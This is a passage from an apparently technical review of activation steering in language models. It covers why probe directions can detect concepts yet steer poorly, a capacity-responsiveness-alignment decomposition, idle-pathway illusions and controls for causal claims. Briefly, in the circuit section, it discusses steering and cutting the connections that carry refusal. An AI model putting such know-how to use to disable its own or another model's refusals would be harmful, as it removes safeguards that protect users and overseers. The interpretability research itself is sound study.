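| Direction that separated the outcomes best | 0.156 |
| Probe trained on one conflict, α = 5 (range of four) | 0.11–0.26 |
| Average of the four probes, α = 5 | 0.395 |
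| Average of the four probes, α = 7 | 0.530 |

The direction that best separated the outcomes barely steered the model, while the average of the probes quadrupled compliance. Averaging may help because it cancels what is specific to each conflict, as it seemed to do for the refusal directions. Steering with the average still had no effect in two of the eight test conditions, and the steering results cover only one model and four conflicts about format and wording.

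Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*. They had models write a heading before each step, such as "Reasoning" or "Code", and steered at the heading to discourage unnecessary tool use. In Llama 3.1 70B, a linear probe separated the two headings perfectly on validation data. The model made 1.235 tool calls per maths problem when steered along the probe direction, compared with 0.235 when steered along the difference of means. The unsteered model made 3.53 calls per problem in the main test, so the probe direction probably had some effect, but much less than the difference of means, which separated the headings less cleanly.

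Steering can also fail completely at layers where a probe classifies the activations accurately. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested Gemma 2 2B on prompts with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". A trained probe had over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. Applying the model's output matrix directly to an intermediate activation, and checking whether it gave the right answer, predicted steering success better. Across 24 concepts in five models, the peak accuracy of this method had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

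Part of that correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers are close to zero. Without those concepts, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models. The test also favours late layers, because a one-token answer depends on a single set of logits. In the same paper, steering at the middle layer worked for refusal.

Different attention heads may be best for reading a concept and for controlling the model's output. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms, in four models. They ranked heads once by how much a head's output helped the model answer when the examples in the prompt were scrambled, and once by how consistently a head represented the same relation across languages and question formats. The top five heads in the two rankings never overlapped, and the top ten shared at most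 one.

Both sets of heads could steer the model, but the effect of the heads that drive answers depended more on the format of the source questions. In one test, a prompt mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". The vector from the heads that drive answers raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points when it was built from open questions in English. When it was built from multiple-choice questions, it raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The vector from the consistent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whatever the format of the source questions. A head can therefore represent a concept fairly abstractly without being among those that normally matter most for the answer.

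### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a way to locate such failures. They split the effect of a small push into three factors:

change in the concept's probability ≈ α · σ(Jv) · σ(r) · Corr(r, Jv)

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the steered activation, so Jv is the change in each token's logit per unit of α. The vector r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. Both the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

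The formula follows from the derivative of the softmax. In the solvable model, a token's probability changed at a rate of p(z) times the difference between M(z) and the average M. The same holds for a real transformer at small α, with Jv in place of M. Adding up these rates over the concept's tokens gives the covariance of r and Jv, which is the product of their standard deviations and their correlation.

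In the earlier joy example, σ(Jv) is √0.7 ≈ 0.84, σ(r) is √(0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 0.36 and the correlation is 0.84. Their product is 0.25, so at α = 0.1 the formula predicts that joy gains 2.5 percentage points. The exact gain is 2.7.

Shafran and Geva define the capacity of a direction, σ(Jv), as how much of a push along it later layers pass on to the logits, regardless of which tokens become more likely. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, out of several thousand dimensions. Ordinary probes put part of their weight on directions that have little effect on later layers. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the 128 most sensitive directions for each concept, the median steering score rose by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Low capacity therefore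 explains part of why a direction can detect a concept well but steer it poorly.

The factor σ(r) measures how responsive the concept is in the current context. For a concept with total probability q, it equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 at q = 50% and about 0.1 at both 1% and 99%. As long as steered text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that tokens gained went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely, so steering mostly shifts probability among continuations the context already supports.

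Alignment is the correlation between r and Jv, and it determines the sign of the effect. If alignment is negative, adding the vector suppresses the concept. Shafran and Geva computed the direction that would best promote each concept in each context. For the same concept in different contexts, these directions usually had a cosine similarity below 0.2. The best direction for one context kept at most 40% of its alignment in another, and less than 10% in early layers.

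The effect of steering also depends on which token is steered. With the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", steering towards green at the earlier word "green" had 3.2 times the first-order effect of steering at the final token. The final token had higher capacity, but its alignment was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green".

Shafran and Geva tested the factors on ordinary text by steering with difference-of-means vectors for 50 concepts on 16,000 web passages. They compared the highest and lowest quarters of cases on each factor. Low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, steering made the concept less likely.

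The last result is partly true by definition, since a negative correlation means that small pushes have a negative effect. But it does show that ordinary contexts produce negative correlations with vectors built in the usual way, as one would expect from anti-steerable inputs. The 95% figure also depends on measuring probability, which moves less than log-odds when a concept starts out rare.

The factors can also be used to test other explanations of failure. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steering towards "she" raised its probability by only 0.012, which the paper attributes to a starting probability of about 0.4 that left little room to rise. Low capacity or poor alignment is a more likely cause, because responsiveness at 0.4 is 0.49, almost the maximum.

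### A pathway that is normally idle

All three factors concern control. The direction that best promotes a concept might work through a pathway that carries no signal on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda's 2023 paper *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes this problem in subspace patching, where an experimenter replaces only the part of an activation along chosen directions with its value from another input.

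A small network much like their own example shows how the illusion arises. For an input x, its activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output is therefore x. The first coordinate follows the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero. Only the third does any work. The table shows what happens at x = 1 when values come from a run with x = 5:

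| Intervention | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Replace the component along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Remove the component along (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |
| Replace the first coordinate only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Replace the second coordinate only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Replace the third coordinate only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The direction (1, 1, 0) passes nearly every test. One can read x from it perfectly, patching or steering along it changes the output, and removing it sets the output to zero. Yet the network never uses it. The patch copies information from the first coordinate into the second, which is normally inactive. Patching the two coordinates separately reveals this, because neither patch has any effect.

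Makelov and colleagues reported the same pattern in language models on two tasks, recalling facts and identifying which person in a sentence receives an object. In the second task, where earlier work had traced the model's computation, they also found a subspace that passed their checks, so they did not conclude that subspace patching is useless.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. The definition also depends on which inputs are tested. The second coordinate is zero for every input to the small network, but in a language model, a pathway that is idle on one kind of prompt may be active on another. The reply therefore gives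 a reason to test more varied inputs before calling a result an illusion. Researchers still need to check the pathway, because the arithmetic in the table holds under either definition.

Steering can activate an idle pathway more directly than patching can. In the small network, adding α to the second coordinate raises the output by 2α, even though no input changes that coordinate. The likelihood of this problem depends on how the steering vector is made. A difference of means points along (1, 0, 1), so it has no component in the idle coordinate. The direction with the largest effect per unit of length is (0, 2, 1), and four fifths of its squared length lies in the idle coordinate. Vectors optimised for their effect are therefore more likely to have this problem than averages of ordinary activations.

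### Editing a state that the model computes with

To show that a model uses a direction, we need to know what should happen next if it does. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* sets up a case where this is known. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow moves through an eight-state puzzle and write down the state after each move. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token for this bit, they changed the activation to represent the opposite value and left the text unchanged.

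If the model computes with the edited value, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random directions. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. The edit therefore gave the model a state to work from rather than pushing it towards a fixed answer. The result held in a Mistral model, with 93% and 94% agreement.

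They then tried a steering vector, built from the average outputs of a few attention heads, on the first version of the puzzle. It produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, which looks similar to the direct edit's result if one checks only the answers. But the added vector was about twice as large as the direct edit, and only 6 to 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that held the state. The researchers acknowledge that later layers might still convert it into the right form.

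Their other tests used two word tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. The prompts contained scrambled examples, and steering was meant to make the model do the task anyway. For each prompt, a version with correct examples supplied the activation that the model naturally reaches when it does the task. In the table, 1 is the effect of inserting those natural activations at the last token in all remaining layers:

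| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the natural activation | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector at the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The full-strength vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the natural activations. They controlled the answer without recreating the activation the model normally has at that layer.

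A step of natural size along the direction may still push the answer the right way, but by far too little to explain how the model does the task. If the effect were exactly proportional to strength, shrinking the Qwen vector 77 times, to its natural size, would leave an effect of 0.544/77 ≈ 0.007, which is what the researchers measured. In Llama, the same calculation gives 0.032, about twice the measured value.

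In the test that subtracted the vector again at a later layer, the effect remained only when the subtraction came late in the network. This remaining effect is hard to interpret because comparison directions had also begun to affect the answer by that depth.

The researchers also tested whether the vectors simply signal "the correct answer" by assigning the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapping the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the new assignment in 93% of pairs and Llama in 70%. The steering effect didn't follow the new assignment in either model, and part of the effect stayed with the same label.

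The models may still use these directions. The researchers replaced the activation only at the last token, so the earlier tokens still carried the scrambled examples. The task could also be represented at other positions or spread over several layers. The researchers chose one task, layer and strength per model because steering worked well there, so the results show how a successful vector can work, but not how often vectors work this way.

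### Circuits that carry a steering effect

Another way to connect a direction's control over the output with the model's own use of that direction is to trace how the steering vector affects the output. Cheng and colleagues did this for refusal by looking for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that reproduces the effect of steering. About 10% of the model's connections were enough, even when the researchers measured the effect over several generated tokens. Vectors built by different methods relied on circuits that worked in much the same way.

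This makes it less likely that each vector happens to disturb the model in its own way. If several methods produce refusal through the same small circuit, that circuit is presumably part of how the model can refuse, though it could matter mainly under steering. Cutting the same connections in the unsteered model and giving it harmful requests would help settle this. If the model stopped refusing but otherwise wrote normally, the circuit would be part of ordinary refusal too.

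Finding a direction and finding the connections through which it acts are separate tasks. In the first version of the puzzle experiments, one direction was enough to hold the hidden bit, and cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the second version, two directions were enough. Cutting any single connection removed at most 24% of the effect, and cutting four together removed about 69%.

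### Controls for a causal claim

A steering result is weak evidence about a particular direction unless other pushes of the same size fail to produce it. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and added the probe weights to Qwen2 7B while it answered 617 questions from TruthfulQA. The share of wrong answers fell from 0.61 at a steering strength of α = −5 to 0.52 at α = 5, a swing of 9.1 points in the intended direction, compared with −0.8 for random directions and −0.3 for perpendicular ones. The unsteered rate was 0.56, so steering at α = 5 lowered it by only about 4 points.

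The two controls are nearly the same test, because random vectors hardly overlap with the learned direction, and Cho and colleagues made their perpendicular vectors by removing that small overlap. Both controls still show that the 9.1 points don't come from disturbance in general. The evidence is weaker in some of the other five models. The smallest swing was 2.8 points, while the smallest difference between the learned and perpendicular directions was 4.1. In the model with the smallest swing, the perpendicular direction must therefore have moved the error rate at least 1.3 points the opposite way from the learned direction, so some of the apparent advantage comes from the control.

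Random directions are also an easy comparison to beat, because they tend to have little effect on later layers. Shafran and Geva found that difference-of-means directions had 90% more capacity than random ones, so a random vector usually disturbs the output less than a concept vector of the same length. Sadeghi and Becker therefore matched random and concept vectors by their side effect on neutral text instead of by length. Vectors for other concepts are another useful control, since they worked as well as the intended vector in the Qwen word task.

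Several other checks address particular mistakes:

- **Broken text.** One setting in the instruction-conflict study appeared to raise compliance to 0.276, but 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops.
- **Surface form.** Chen and colleagues built a vector from headings that said "Code" and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B in a format without such headings. It still removed 64% of tool calls, so it doesn't merely suppress the word.
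- **Natural size.** If an effect appears only at many times the normal variation along a direction, it is evidence of control but weak evidence of use.
- **The right outcome.** When Cho and colleagues removed the correctness direction, classifiers could no longer detect correctness. This shows that the direction is necessary for detection. To show that the model needs it, one would have to measure whether its answers change.

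### Two views of inconsistent steering

If the controls are sound and steering still works only on some inputs, that could be evidence against the direction having a causal role. A variable should represent the same thing in every later step that uses it. The hidden bit in the puzzle nearly met this standard, because the model combined the edited value with whatever move came next. A vector that promotes a concept on two thirds of inputs and suppresses it on the rest is far from meeting it, and so is an inverted-steering vector, whose sign the experimenter has to find by trial. On this view, such a direction correlates with the concept and happens to affect the output, but the model probably represents the concept in some other way.

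The test itself may instead be at fault. Adding one fixed vector assumes that the same direction and strength suit every context, and Shafran and Geva's measurements suggest that they don't. Shafran and Geva conclude that a direction has no fixed causal strength, since its effect depends on the context and the rest of the computation. An edit may also fail because it was applied at the wrong token or layer, as the recipe experiments with 512 concepts showed, or because later layers compensate for it. The model could then use the concept on every input even though the fixed vector sometimes fails.

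Which view is right depends partly on how broad the original claim is. Frequent reversals are strong evidence against the claim that one direction represents honesty throughout a model, but only weak evidence against the claim that the direction contributes to honest answers in some contexts. The narrower claim is hard to refute because its defenders can blame any failure on an unsuitable context. To make it testable, they would have to predict where the direction should matter and what should happen when they change it by an amount within its normal range of variation.

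Steering vector fields, which let the vector vary with the context, raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions, as one would expect if a fixed edit was part of the problem. But a method with more freedom to find effective directions also has more chances to find a pathway that is normally idle. The higher accuracy therefore shows that the directions can control the model's output, but not that the model normally uses them.
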